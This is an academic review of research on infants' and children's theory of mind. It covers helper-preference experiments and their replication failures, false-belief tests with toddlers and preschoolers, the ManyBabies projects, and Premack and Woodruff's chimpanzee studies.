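No elephant in the show was mistaken about the lion. Even if the infants registered that the offstage elephants were ignorant, they need not have represented any belief. They would only need to think that the elephants didn't see, and that the doors the elephants opened were therefore no evidence of whether they meant to help.

Woo and Spelke explain that false beliefs are harder to attribute because the observer has to credit someone with a view of the world that differs from both reality and the observer's own view. An infant who recognizes that an elephant is ignorant only has to leave part of the elephant's view blank. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) similarly suggest that young children may track what others know and don't know without consistently representing the contents of their beliefs. *Knowledge before belief* goes further and argues that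 representing someone as knowing something is not just representing a true belief, and that children can represent knowledge before they can represent beliefs. If so, a child could pass every test of knowledge and ignorance and still be unable to represent a belief.

To test for the stronger ability, Woo and Spelke showed 15-month-olds a misinformed helper, using two boxes in place of the doors.

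## Later studies of how infants judge helpers

The box and door experiments only work if infants like helpers. An infant who doesn't care who helps whom will reach for either puppet, so the choice won't show what the infant thinks the puppets know. Hamlin and colleagues could take this liking for granted in 2013, but researchers have since disputed it.

### Whether infants prefer helpers at all

In the hill experiment that Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom published in 2007, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the character that had pushed the climber up. Infants also preferred the helper to a neutral character, and a neutral character to the hinderer.

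Other laboratories have had trouble getting the same result. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, repeated a later study in which a puppet struggles to open a box with a toy inside. In that study, 75% of nine-month-olds had chosen the helper. Two separate teams failed to reproduce this, though one followed the published method as closely as it could. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the hill experiment with animated videos and detailed advice from Hamlin on the procedure. Of 32 infants aged 14 to 16 months, 16 chose the helper. In their 2023 review, Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues list seven failed and three successful replications of the preference for helpers.

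The largest test is ManyBabies 4, in which 37 laboratories ran the same preregistered version of the hill experiment. Lucca and colleagues (2025), in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, report that the laboratories tested 1,018 infants between five and a half and ten and a half months old and included 567 in the results. Among infants who saw a climber being pushed, 49.3% chose the helper. Among those who saw the same pushes applied to an inanimate object, 55.9% chose the character that pushed upwards. These figures don't differ reliably from chance or from each other. The first group had about 300 infants, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 44% to 55%, so any preference for the helper or hinderer in this version of the experiment is probably small.

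By contrast, a meta-analysis by Margoni and Surian (2018) pooled experiments on helpful and unhelpful characters and found that roughly two in three infants chose the helpful one. Margoni and Shepperd argued in 2020 that failures to find this preference had so far been about as common as expected if the preference was real and the samples were small. That was a reasonable reply to a study of 32 infants, but it doesn't explain the ManyBabies 4 result. If two in three infants really preferred the helper, a group of 300 would almost never split evenly.

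A better reply is that the hill may be a poor way of showing helping to infants. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026) used a show in which a bear drops its ball and a rabbit either rolls it back or runs off with it. They chose this show because the meta-analysis had found a larger effect for it than for the box. Twenty-four infants watched at home over a video call, then saw the two rabbits side by side for 30 seconds. The infants spent 61% of their looking time on the helper, and 22 of the 24 looked at it for longer than at the hinderer. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin add that the preference still appears in meta-analytic estimates that include the failed replications.

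Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between 22 out of 24 and 49%. The two studies used different shows and different measures (looking in one, reaching in the other), and either difference could matter. Most likely, infants of this age prefer helpers in some shows and not in others, and nobody has yet worked out which features of the shows are responsible.

No laboratory appears to have published a direct replication of the door-lifting experiment. The failures in the hill experiments don't refute it, since its own infants preferred the informed helper by 24 to 6. But they do affect how well it can distinguish between the two levels, because that depends on how strong the preference for informed helpers really is. The ratio in favour of the full level is about 8 to 1 if that preference is 65%, but drops below 3 to 1 at 60% and to about 1.4 to 1 at 55%. A replication that found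 a weak preference for the informed helper would weaken the case for the full level, even if the offstage group split evenly again.

### Bouncing and gaze

Some researchers doubt that the original hill result had anything to do with helping. Scarf and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, noticed that the climber bounced when it reached the top, which it did only after the helper pushed it up. Infants might simply like whichever character they associate with the bouncing. When the climber instead bounced only after the hinderer pushed it down, infants preferred the hinderer.

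In *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, Hamlin (2015) replied with experiments that compared the effect of the bouncing with that of a social cue, whether the climber gazed towards its goal. Infants preferred the helper when the climber looked up the hill, even if it never bounced. Hamlin argues that the gaze makes it clear what the climber wants, and that without a goal there is nothing to help with. If so, a small detail of the staging could decide whether a replication succeeds. But gaze is also a visible cue, so its importance doesn't prove that infants are attributing a goal.

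The door-lifting experiment is less open to explanations like the bouncing one, because in every version the lion did the same thing after an elephant lifted a door.

### Helpers who try and fail

The door show did not settle whether infants judge a helper's intention or only the result. Hamlin tested this in another 2013 study, of failed attempts to help and harm. According to Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues, infants reached for the agent that meant to help even if it did not succeed. Under the goal-completion account, infants should have had no reason to prefer that agent, since the agent in need got nothing either way.

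Infants also seem to expect others to care about intentions. Lee and colleagues (2015), in *The Development of Infants' Sensitivity to Behavioral Intentions*, showed infants an agent that was helped, successfully or not, and then approached either the helper or the hinderer. Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues cite this as evidence that infants expect the recipient to favour the helper, even one that tried and failed.

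*Core Moral Concepts and the Sense of Fairness in Human Infants* (Surian, Parise and Geraci, 2025) reviews similar results from research on fairness. In one experiment, ten-month-olds saw a distributor give a strawberry to one of two recipients, then try and fail to deliver a second. Some distributors tried to give it to the recipient who had none, others to the one who already had one. The recipients ended up with the same amounts in both cases, but infants looked longer when a third character approached the unfair distributor, as if they had expected it to approach the fair one. In two further studies of failed distributions, infants of nine and even four months favoured the distributor that had tried to be fair. These studies show that infants are sensitive to intentions, but not that they attribute a goal that depends on someone else's goal, because a distributor may just want an even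 split.

Someone who helps by accident produces the result without intending it, the reverse of a failed attempt. In 2017, Woo, Steckler and colleagues found that infants prefer deliberate helpers to accidental ones. Together with the findings on failed attempts, this is fairly good evidence that goal completion does not fully explain infants' choices.

Infants' preference for a puppet that tries to help and fails is weaker evidence that they attribute second-order goals. When a puppet tugs at a lid and fails to open it, the infant may think the puppet just wants the box open. The infant could then like the puppet because it wants the same thing as the agent in need, or because it moves in the same way. To show that infants attribute a second-order goal, an experiment would have to change what the agent in need wants and find that the infant expects the helper to act differently as a result.

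### What the helper knows

Infants who expect helpers to act on what they know should also expect helpers to act on what they have been told. Hobbs and Spelke (2015), in *Goal attributions and instrumental helping at 14 and 24 months of age*, describe experiments by Martin, Onishi and Vouloumanos that tested this. One person repeatedly reached for one of two objects while a second person was away. Later, only the second person could reach the objects. The first person looked at the second and either spoke or coughed, and the second handed over one of them.

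After the speech, infants of six and twelve months looked longer if the second person handed over the wrong object, which suggests that they had expected the right one. After the cough, they looked longer at the wrong object only if the second person had watched the reaching.

These results help distinguish the two levels because the experiments varied the helper's knowledge of another person's goal. A mid-level observer should expect the right object after a cough whether or not the helper had watched, but infants expected it only if the helper had some way of finding out. The experiments also help with a problem in the door show, where the offstage elephants were both less familiar and less informed. Here the helper who had been away was equally unfamiliar in the speech and cough versions, and infants still had a clear expectation after the speech.

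A simpler explanation is still possible. Speech and shared presence are both signs that two people are interacting, and infants might expect interacting people to converge on the same object, without thinking about what either person knows. The infants would then be using their own knowledge of which object the first person likes, and treating the speech only as a sign that the two people are cooperating.

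Hobbs and Spelke suggest a similar explanation for the door-lifting experiment. Infants may prefer characters that do the same as others or act on the same things, provided the characters can see each other. The offstage elephants couldn't see the lion, so the preference would disappear. But this account doesn't easily explain the one-toy version, in which the elephants did watch the lion and infants still had no favourite. It would need an extra assumption about why acting on the same toy as the lion matters only when the lion had a choice.

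Surian and colleagues describe another experiment in which a character's knowledge mattered. Ten-month-olds were surprised when a character rewarded an unfair distributor after watching the distribution, but they had no particular expectation when the character could not have seen it. As with the offstage elephants, the evidence that infants are sensitive to ignorance is a null effect.

### Helpers with a false belief

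A misinformed helper allows a stronger test, because the infant's choice should reverse, not just disappear. In Woo and Spelke's experiments, a bear repeatedly took the same toy out of one of two boxes, and two rabbits helped it open the lid. The bear then left, and hands swapped the toys between the boxes while the rabbits either watched or were offstage. When the bear came back, one rabbit opened the box that now held the bear's favourite toy, and the other opened the box where that toy used to be.

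If the rabbits had seen the swap, the one that opened the toy's new box was helping. If they had missed it, a helpful rabbit would open the old box, and the one that opened the new box gave the bear its toy only by mistake. The lids hid what was inside the boxes, so rabbits that missed the swap stayed misinformed.

| What the toddler considers | Rabbits saw the swap | Rabbits missed the swap |
|---|---|---|
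| Only the outcome, or assumes that everyone knows where the toy is | Prefers the rabbit at the new box | Prefers the rabbit at the new box |
| Whether the rabbits know, but not what they wrongly believe | Prefers the rabbit at the new box | No preference |
| What the rabbits believe | Prefers the rabbit at the new box | Prefers the rabbit at the old box |

The 15-month-olds' choices fit the last row. When the rabbits had seen the swap, 17 of 22 toddlers reached for the rabbit at the new box. When the rabbits had missed it, 19 of 24 reached for the rabbit at the old box. The last two rows can be compared with the calculation that gave a ratio of 5.8 for the door experiment. The result of 19 out of 24 is about 32 times as probable if toddlers have a preference of unknown strength for the rabbit at the old box as it is if they have no preference.

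The first experiment was flawed because the boxes were transparent for the toddlers whose rabbits saw the swap and opaque for the others. With opaque boxes, toddlers might have thought that the bear wanted the box itself. A second experiment therefore used opaque boxes throughout. It took place over video calls during the pandemic, so Woo and Spelke measured looking instead of reaching. The 48 toddlers spent 58% of their looking time on the well-meaning rabbit when the rabbits had seen the swap and 57% when they had not. These preferences were modest, but toddlers favored the rabbit that gave the bear its toy only when the rabbits had seen the swap.

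Toddlers might also have liked the rabbit at the old box for acting like the bear, which had always gone to that box. Woo and Spelke ruled this out by moving the toys twice. The rabbits watched the toys change boxes, then left, and the hands put the toys back where they had started. A well-meaning rabbit would now open the box that the bear had not used. All 24 toddlers in this experiment saw rabbits with a false belief, and they spent 58% of their looking time on the rabbit that opened that box.

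Toddlers may still use a rule such as "helpers go to where they last saw the toy", without representing beliefs. To check that the show at least calls for reasoning about beliefs, Woo and Spelke presented a version of it to 55 six- and seven-year-olds. When the rabbits had missed the swap, 28 of 29 children said the rabbits would look for the toy in its old box, and the children tended to judge the well-meaning rabbit nicer or more helpful. These results support the interpretation of the show, but older children may reach the same answer as toddlers in a different way.

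The rabbits know which toy the bear likes and are wrong only about where it is. In the office corridor example, this is as if Paul knew that Maria wanted the archive, but somebody had swapped the signs on the doors while he was out. Paul's second-order belief, in the 2013 sense, would be false only if he thought that Maria wanted the storeroom.

Toddlers who pass Woo and Spelke's test have therefore gone beyond the mid level in one respect, since they don't assume that the helper knows everything they know. But they have not shown that they can attribute a false belief about someone's goal. To test that, the bear would have to change which toy it wants while the rabbits were away, so that a well-meaning rabbit would open the box with the toy the bear no longer wants.

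### Limits at 11 and 14 months

Other experiments suggest that infants' grasp of helping is patchy. Hobbs and Spelke had toddlers do the helping themselves. An actor repeatedly reached for one of two objects, and later asked the child for help when both were out of her reach. If she could see the object she wanted, and looked and reached towards it, 14-month-olds gave her the right one. If she could see neither object, the child had to remember which one she had reached for before. In that case, 24-month-olds chose correctly, but 14-month-olds did not.

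This result is hard to reconcile with the door-lifting experiment, in which ten-month-olds had to remember the lion's preference in much the same way. Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about how infants understand help from how they give it, because a child may be too shy to help or unwilling to make the effort. But shyness doesn't explain this failure, since the 14-month-olds did hand over an object in every experiment. A separate test showed that they had registered which object the actor was reaching for, but they didn't use that information when choosing what to give her. Acting on another person's preference may be harder than judging somebody else who does, or the younger infants' judgments may require less understanding than they seem to.

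Infants also have difficulty combining several pieces of evidence about one character. In two further experiments, Woo, Tsang and Hamlin changed the ball show so that one rabbit behaved out of character once. For example, one rabbit returned the ball four times and then ran off with it, while the other ran off with it all five times. The exception would make little difference to an observer who kept a simple tally. If the observer estimates how likely each rabbit is to help by adding one to its helpful acts and dividing by its total number of acts plus two, the first rabbit scores 5/7 and the second 1/7. The first rabbit's share of the two scores combined is 83%, the same as if it had helped four times and the other had hindered four times.

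The infants did much worse than that. When the odd act came last, only 27 of 48 looked longer at the more helpful rabbit. One planned analysis found a preference for that rabbit, but an analysis of the proportion of looking time did not reach significance. The infants also didn't look significantly longer when the rabbit changed its behaviour, so they may not have noticed the change. When the odd act came first, they showed no sign of a preference.

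The 2013 computer model can weigh a mixed record like this. The experiment did not test whether infants can, because the elephants in the puppet show never changed their behaviour. Eleven-month-olds apparently cannot weigh mixed records reliably, even when they don't have to think about who knows what.

### Disagreement over what infants understand

Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues argue that researchers have asked what infants infer from helping without first establishing what infants take helping to be. They set out three possibilities, and only two involve a second-order goal, which both mid and full theory of mind require.

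| Concept of helping | What the infant thinks the helper is doing | Second-order goal? | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mature | Making it easier or more rewarding for the other agent to reach its goal | Yes | Infants distinguish more help from less |
| Enabling | Making it possible for the other agent to reach its goal | Yes | Infants recognize help only if the other agent would have failed without it |
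| Joint action | Working with the other agent towards a shared goal | No | Infants have no preference between the helper and the agent it helps |

The mature concept is close to the reward formula in *Help or Hinder*, in which a helper gains when the other agent does. It is demanding for an infant, who has to compare what happened with what would have happened without help, and to represent one agent's goal inside another's. The enabling concept requires only comparing success with failure. Most of the shows begin with an agent that tries and fails, so infants could respond correctly using only the enabling concept.

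The joint-action concept, which could also explain the door-lifting result, matters most for the mid and full levels. An infant who has only this concept should not be surprised if a rabbit helps a bear open a box and then keeps the toy that was in it. An adult would be surprised, because the point of helping was for the bear to have the toy. The infant could still notice that an agent is ignorant or mistaken, so it might pass a test of knowledge without being at either level. The two levels rest on the assumption that second-order goals come before second-order beliefs, which the infant evidence doesn't establish.

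Hindering raises the same problem. Hamlin and colleagues treat a hinderer as wanting the other agent to fail. Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues point out that it could instead have a conflicting goal, such as wanting the ball for itself. They found no tests that tell these interpretations apart. In the ball show, the hinderer runs off with the ball, so an infant could dislike it for taking the ball without thinking it spiteful.

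Woo and Spelke are more confident that infants and toddlers reason about minds, and they think helping is one of the situations that prompt them to do so. In most tests of false belief, a stranger looks for an object for its own benefit, and an infant has little reason to care what the stranger believes. A helper's beliefs matter more, because an infant can use them to judge whether the helper meant well and so would make a good partner. Woo and Spelke suggest this is why their toddlers tracked false beliefs in all three experiments, when many attempts to replicate other false-belief results with toddlers have failed. Hamlin has defended the same view with Woo and others.

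The comparison isn't quite fair, since it sets three experiments from one laboratory against a literature that many laboratories have tried to replicate. The preference for helpers also looked consistent until other groups tested it. Older children do better on spoken questions about beliefs when the situation is more social, which gives Woo and Spelke's idea some support, but Woo and Spelke know of no experiment that tests it directly in infants or younger toddlers. Such an experiment could show toddlers the same toy swap twice, once with a rabbit that wants the toy for itself and once with a rabbit that is getting it for the bear, and measure where they expect the rabbit to look each time. If Woo and Spelke are right, toddlers should do better when the rabbit is acting for the bear.

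## The order in which children come to attribute goals, knowledge and beliefs

If mid and full theory of mind are levels, children should reach the mid level before the full one. They can't reach the full level without the second-order goals of the mid level, because the full level includes them by definition, but this doesn't show that any child spends time at the mid level. The 2013 experiment could not show this either, because all its infants were about ten months old and seemed to be past the mid level already. Most of the evidence on order comes from studies without helpers, which test whether children understand that someone wants an object or is wrong about where it is.

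### Goals and perception in the first year

The best-known evidence that infants attribute goals comes from Woodward's work on reaching. *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (Zimmer, 2025) credits Woodward's 1998 study with showing that infants as young as six months have expectations about simple goals such as grasping an object. In 2012, Cannon and Woodward adapted the method to test prediction. Eleven-month-olds watched films of a hand grasping one of two objects. The objects then swapped places, and the hand reached out but stopped between them. The infants looked to the object the hand had grasped before, now in its new place, as if they expected the hand to go there.

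Infants also seem to expect agents to pursue their goals efficiently, as inverse planning assumes. Schuwerk and Rakoczy (2021), in *Social Interaction in Infancy*, describe a 1995 study by Gergely and colleagues in which an animated figure repeatedly jumped over an obstacle to reach a goal. Once the obstacle was gone, infants looked longer when the figure still jumped than when it went straight to the goal.

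The age at which infants succeed depends on the measure. When a person picked up an object and put it in a bucket, 12-month-olds looked at the bucket before the object got there, but six-month-olds did not. Zimmer also reports that later studies failed to replicate Cannon and Woodward's result, because children aged one to three expected the hand to repeat its movement rather than follow the object. They did expect it to follow the object when the object's location varied from trial to trial. This supports the design of the puppet show, in which the toys swapped places between the lion's grasps.

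*Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals* (Burnside, Neumann and Poulin-Dubois, 2020) reports that by nine months, infants don't assume that one person shares another's goals or preferences. Full and mid theory of mind both depend on this, because an observer can't judge whether the elephant serves the lion's goal without treating that goal as the lion's own.

Infants begin to understand what other people can see towards the end of their first year. They crawl around a barrier to find out what someone is looking at, and they don't follow the head turn of a person in a blindfold. From about their first birthday, they also distinguish objects that are new to another person from objects that are not. Zimmer notes that infants make this distinction when they have been playing with the other person, but fail when they have only watched that person look at the objects. This limit matters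 for the puppet show because the ten-month-olds there only watched.

These ages suggest that infants understand goals some months before they understand what others have seen. The comparison is weak, though, because each age comes from a different task, and a task about seeing may be harder to follow.

### Wellman and Liu's scale

Preschool children can answer questions, so researchers can compare tasks more directly with them. In 2004, Wellman and Liu published a set of closely matched tasks, each about a different kind of mental state. The table lists them in the usual order of difficulty, with examples from the office corridor.

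| Step | What the child understands | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Diverse desires | Two people can want different things | Maria wants to go to the archive, and Paul would rather go to the storeroom |
| Diverse beliefs | Two people can believe different things about the same situation | Maria thinks the archive is on the left, Paul thinks it is on the right, and the child doesn't know who is correct |
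| Knowledge access | Someone can be ignorant of a fact | Paul has never looked behind the door, so he doesn't know what is there |
| False belief | Someone can believe something untrue | Paul thinks the archive is on the right, and the child knows that it is on the left |
| Hidden emotion | Someone can feel one thing and show another | Paul smiles, although he is annoyed |

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that studies of hundreds of preschoolers in North America and Europe have consistently found this order. If the tasks form a scale, and not just an average order of difficulty, a child who passes the false-belief task should usually have passed the first three as well. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* (de Villiers and de Villiers, 2025) describes the sequence as generally accepted, but adds that researchers don't know whether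 each step is necessary for the next.

Children in China, Japan and Singapore tend to take the two middle steps in the opposite order, understanding knowledge access before diverse beliefs. The encyclopedia links this to conversation at home, since Chinese parents talk to their children more about knowing and American parents more about thinking. Deaf children with hearing parents often miss such conversations. In the United States and Australia, they follow the same order as their hearing peers, but often reach steps in adolescence that other children reach before school. The pace therefore depends heavily on experience, and the order of the two middle steps apparently does too.

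In both sequences, desires come first, and false beliefs come after both knowledge and diverse beliefs. In the western sequence, children understand diverse beliefs before they understand ignorance. This may be because the child doesn't know the truth in the diverse-beliefs task, so neither belief conflicts with what the child knows. That conflict arises only in the false-belief task.

None of the five tasks tests for the mid or the full level. The desires in the first task are first-order goals. A child could pass all five without having to work out whether one person wants another to succeed.

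### False beliefs and language

Wimmer and Perner published the first test of the Sally and Anne type in 1983, and none of their three-year-olds passed it. *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) pooled 178 studies. Fewer than 20% of children answered correctly at two and a half, about 50% at three and a half, and older children did better.

When the younger children answer wrongly, they consistently give the object's real location. Like a mid-level observer, they assume that the other person knows where it is. Three-year-olds who answer in words therefore seem to make the mistake that ten-month-olds avoided in the puppet show.

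Part of the difficulty may lie in the language of the question. De Villiers and de Villiers describe a task in which a woman says she has found her slipper, but the object turns out to be a mouse. Asked "What did the woman say she found?", three-year-olds answer "mouse". They don't have to infer what the woman thinks, because she has just said it, but they do have to understand a sentence that is true as a whole and contains a false clause. Sentences about wanting are easier, since "to play in the garden" in "Anna wanted him to play in the garden" is neither true nor false.

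De Villiers and de Villiers followed 258 children aged three to five for several months. By the final round of tests, children's grasp of these false clauses was the main direct influence on their reasoning about false beliefs, although vocabulary and the ability to suppress a tempting answer had contributed earlier. If this is right, desires may come first on Wellman and Liu's scale partly because sentences about wanting have simpler grammar. Grammar can't be the whole explanation, since studies of Cantonese-speaking children suggest that they can understand false beliefs without first mastering such clauses.

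### Whether infants track beliefs

To avoid problems with language, researchers have measured where infants look and for how long. In a 2005 study by Onishi and Baillargeon, 15-month-olds watched a person hide a toy in one of two boxes. The toy then moved to the other box, sometimes without the person seeing. Infants looked longer when the mistaken person reached for the box that held the toy, as if they had expected her to reach for the other one.

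Southgate and colleagues thought the infants might merely have treated the person as ignorant, and in 2007 they published a stricter test. A puppet bear hid a ball in one of two boxes in front of an actor, then took the ball away while the actor was turned away. The ball was now in neither box, so a child who thought only about its real location had no reason to favour either box. When the actor turned back, 25-month-olds looked towards the box where she wrongly believed the ball to be. In 2010, Kovács and colleagues reported signs of belief tracking in infants under one year old.

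If these results are sound, children can track false beliefs at least two years before they can answer questions about them. One explanation, which Powell and colleagues discuss, is that answering a question about what someone will do leaves a toddler with too few mental resources to think about the false belief. Moll, Ni and Stekeler (2022) instead propose two steps. Infants and toddlers first respond practically to a mistaken person they are interacting with, and only at preschool age can they reflect on the person's view and judge it wrong. This proposal would fit infants' better performance with a play partner, but it gives little reason to expect infants to succeed when they are watching a puppet show.

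Other researchers think that infants use something simpler than belief attribution, such as the rule that people look for things where they last saw them. Burnside and colleagues found support for this view when they gave infants a version of the Onishi and Baillargeon task in which the agent changed. They concluded that infants generalise beliefs from one person to another. Adults attribute a false belief only to someone who missed the relevant event, so an infant who extends it to somebody else may be tracking something other than that person's mind.

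The larger problem is replication. Schuwerk and Rakoczy count about 30 published studies with positive results for children under three. These studies come from relatively few laboratories, and the best-known ones tested only about 10 to 25 infants per condition. In *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018) replicated the findings of Southgate and colleagues with adults but not with toddlers. A later attempt by two laboratories also failed, although some of the original researchers took part. When Kulke and Rakoczy reviewed 65 published and unpublished studies, failed and partial replications outnumbered successful ones.

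Many of the failures are hard to interpret because the children did not look ahead to where the agent would go even when the agent had no false belief, so their looking reveals little about how they understand false beliefs. Kaltefleiter (2022) nevertheless found, in a large longitudinal replication, that children aged two to four predicted actions from goals, but the evidence that they predicted actions from beliefs was mixed.

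Schuwerk and Rakoczy also point out that a child's performance on one infant task is a poor predictor of their performance on another, even when both supposedly measure false-belief understanding. They answer "We don't know yet" to the question of whether infants have a full theory of mind, by which they mean representing beliefs as possibly false. They think infants might be tracking only whether a person has seen something, which would still be enough to separate the full level from the mid level in the 2013 sense.

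### ManyBabies 2

ManyBabies 2, a collaboration of 47 laboratories, tested whether toddlers can distinguish knowledge from ignorance. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults. The researchers include supporters and critics of the early findings, among them Baillargeon, Southgate and Hamlin.

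The participants watched animations in which a bear chases a mouse. The mouse runs into a tunnel shaped like an upside-down Y, comes out of one of two exits, and hides in the box there. The bear then enters the tunnel. While the bear is out of sight, a viewer who understands that it wants the mouse should look towards the exit beside the mouse's box. Toddlers and adults both did this in the opening scenes, so the animations worked as a test of whether viewers predicted actions from goals.

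In the test scenes, the mouse hid in one box and then moved to the other. In one version, the bear saw it move. In the other, the bear left after the mouse entered the tunnel, and the bear came back when the mouse was already in the second box. The bear then went into the tunnel, and the picture froze for four seconds. Viewers who kept track of what the bear knew should have looked at the mouse's exit more when the bear had seen the move than when it had not.

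The table gives the percentage of looking time spent on the mouse's exit, calculated from the statistical model in the manuscript that Zimmer reproduces.

| | Bear knows where the mouse is | Bear doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | about 58% | about 38% |
| Toddlers | about 56% | about 66% |

The adults did as predicted. The toddlers looked at the mouse's exit more when the bear was ignorant, which nobody had predicted. The evidence for a difference between the two versions was strong, with a Bayes factor of about 21 to 1. The toddlers' first looks leaned the same way, but that evidence was weak (a Bayes factor of 2.4).

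Neither level explains this pattern. Toddlers at the full level should have looked at the mouse's exit less when the bear was ignorant, while those at the mid level should have looked at it equally in both versions. Schuwerk and colleagues found no clear improvement with age, and toddlers who had anticipated well in the opening scenes were no closer to the adult pattern.

One possible explanation is attention. While the mouse was changing boxes, adults often looked back and forth between the mouse and the bear, especially if the bear was watching. Toddlers mostly watched the mouse, so they may have missed what the bear could see. The two versions also differed slightly in timing. Schuwerk and colleagues had made the scenes complicated so that they could later turn them into a false-belief test with few changes. A simpler scene, in which the mouse hides only once, might give a different result.

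The result is therefore not strong evidence that toddlers can't tell knowledge from ignorance. But it removes some of the support that the ten-month-olds' performance might have drawn from older children, because toddlers about a year older, in a much larger sample, did not show the expected sensitivity to ignorance when no helper was involved. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, conclude from a decade of ManyBabies projects that larger samples alone cannot overcome the limitations of the methods. ManyBabies 2, which has not yet tested false beliefs, is a good example.

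### Beliefs about beliefs

Children come to understand beliefs about beliefs later still. Perner and Wimmer introduced the standard test in 1985. Zimmer puts the typical age of success at six to eight, while Arslan and colleagues put it at five to seven. De Villiers and de Villiers also place the ability in the early school years. More deeply nested reasoning continues to develop into adulthood.

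The 2013 study uses "second-order belief" in an unusual sense, which makes its claim about ten-month-olds less extraordinary. Other children don't understand second-order beliefs in the usual sense until five at the earliest, and perhaps not until eight. The infants' task more closely resembles stories about a well-meaning person who makes a mistake. In one that Woo and Spelke mention, a child puts a classmate's bag in the recycling without knowing that there is a cupcake inside. Children under four tend to condemn such people when they answer in words, so the gap between the infants and older children is about three years. That is still large, and researchers disagree about whether the difficulty of answering questions can explain it.

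### Which orderings the evidence supports

In studies where children answer questions, the best-supported order is that they understand desires first, false beliefs later, and beliefs about beliefs later still. Knowledge and diverse beliefs come between desires and false beliefs, in an order that varies between countries. Studies of children's looking provide better evidence that they attribute goals than that they attribute knowledge or beliefs, and ManyBabies 2 found this difference within the same group of toddlers. These findings are about goals such as catching a mouse, so they are not direct evidence about second-order goals.

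The research on helpers also does not show that second-order goals come before second-order beliefs. Neither Hamlin's failed-attempts study, the door-lifting experiment, nor Woo and Spelke's work measured both in the same children.

Such a study would follow the same children from about six months and show them two kinds of scene. In the first, a helper sees the agent in need change its mind about which toy it wants, and the child has to expect the helper to switch doors. In the second, the helper misses the change. If the levels come in order, some children should at first succeed only with the informed helper, and later with both. Each child would need to see several scenes of each kind, because a single response is weak evidence of what an infant understands.

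## Whether attributing goals without beliefs counts as theory of mind

The usual definition of theory of mind includes goals among mental states, so an observer who attributes goals but not beliefs has part of the capacity. But some philosophers and psychologists think an observer hasn't shown any theory of mind until it can account for another agent's false belief. Others think infants and animals can make sense of goals without treating them as mental states. If either group is right, "mid theory of mind" is a misleading name.

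### Chimpanzees and purpose

The dispute is as old as the term "theory of mind", which Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced in *Does the Chimpanzee Have a Theory of Mind?* The paper describes tests of a 14-year-old chimpanzee called Sarah. She watched four videos of a man in a cage struggling to reach bananas. After each one, she chose between two photographs, one of which showed the man doing something that would solve his problem, such as stepping onto a box. She chose correctly in 21 of 24 trials. Later videos showed other problems. When a man shivered beside a heater that had gone out, for example, Sarah picked the photograph of a burning wick.

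Premack and Woodruff thought that Sarah attributed to the man a purpose and some knowledge of how to achieve it. They also considered a simpler explanation, which they called empathy, in which Sarah understands that the man wants the bananas, adopts his purpose, and picks what she would do in his place. She attributes no knowledge to him. They still counted this as theory of mind, though "a theory of mind restricted to purpose".

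They tested the empathy explanation by changing the man in the cage. When he was Sarah's favourite trainer, she picked the solution in all eight trials. When he was someone she apparently disliked, she picked it in only two of eight, and otherwise chose a mishap, such as the man falling over the box. She was therefore not just choosing what she would have done herself.

Premack and Woodruff guessed that inferences about motivation come before inferences about knowledge, both in evolution and in childhood. They suggested that the distinction between wanting and knowing might be "more biologically real" than textbook headings imply. The same distinction separates the mid level from the full level in the 2013 infant study. Premack and Woodruff had also planned or just begun two experiments that come close to testing these two levels.

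In one proposed test, Sarah would watch a film of a person, O, who is watching a film of another person, P. P is locked in a cage and looking for the right key while a lion approaches. Sarah would already know whether O likes P, and would have to choose the ending O would pick. To do so, she would have to work out whether O wants P to get what P wants, which is a second-order goal. She would not have to work out what O knows, since O can see what P is trying to do.

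In the other experiment, a chimpanzee looks for food in one of 100 containers, and two trainers give it bad advice. One trainer watched where the food went and is lying, while the other was out of the room and is guessing. A chimpanzee that assumed both trainers knew where the food was would resent them equally, but one that kept track of what they had seen would resent only the liar. The guessing trainer is in the same position as the offstage elephants.

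### The argument for false belief

The journal printed commentaries alongside the article. Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, trace the logic of the false-belief test to several of these, including Dennett's *Beliefs about Beliefs* (1978). The argument goes like this:

1. An observer correctly predicts that someone who is looking for chocolate will open the basket.
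2. The observer may have worked this out from the person's belief that the chocolate is in the basket.
3. But the chocolate really is in the basket, so the observer could have made the same prediction from its location alone.
4. This is possible whenever the person's belief is true, so a correct prediction doesn't show that the observer considered the belief.
5. If the belief is false, the chocolate's location leads to the wrong prediction, and an observer who gets it right has probably considered the belief.

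This argument shows why passing a false-belief test is stronger evidence of theory of mind than predicting what a well-informed person will do, but it doesn't show that an observer who fails the test has no theory of mind. Bloom and German give two reasons to think such an observer may still have one.

Young children may fail the false-belief test for reasons unrelated to understanding minds. In the false-photograph task, a child sees someone photograph a scene, the scene changes, and the child has to say what the photograph shows. Three-year-olds fail this too, though it doesn't involve beliefs. Older autistic children pass it but still fail the false-belief test, which suggests that they have a specific difficulty with beliefs that three-year-olds may not have.

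The other reason is that younger children reason about minds in other ways. In a study by O'Neill, two-year-olds who wanted a toy on a shelf they couldn't reach were more likely to name it and gesture towards it if their parent had not seen it put there. Bloom and German conclude that the false-belief test is ingenious and difficult, but measures only one aspect of how people understand other minds.

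The argument also requires that the facts of the situation and the agent's state of mind lead to different predictions, and they can do so without a false belief. When the lion has a flower and a duck in front of it, an observer can't predict which it will take from the toys' locations alone, and has to know something about the lion. Similarly, the offstage elephants lift the same doors as the informed ones and differ only in what they have seen.

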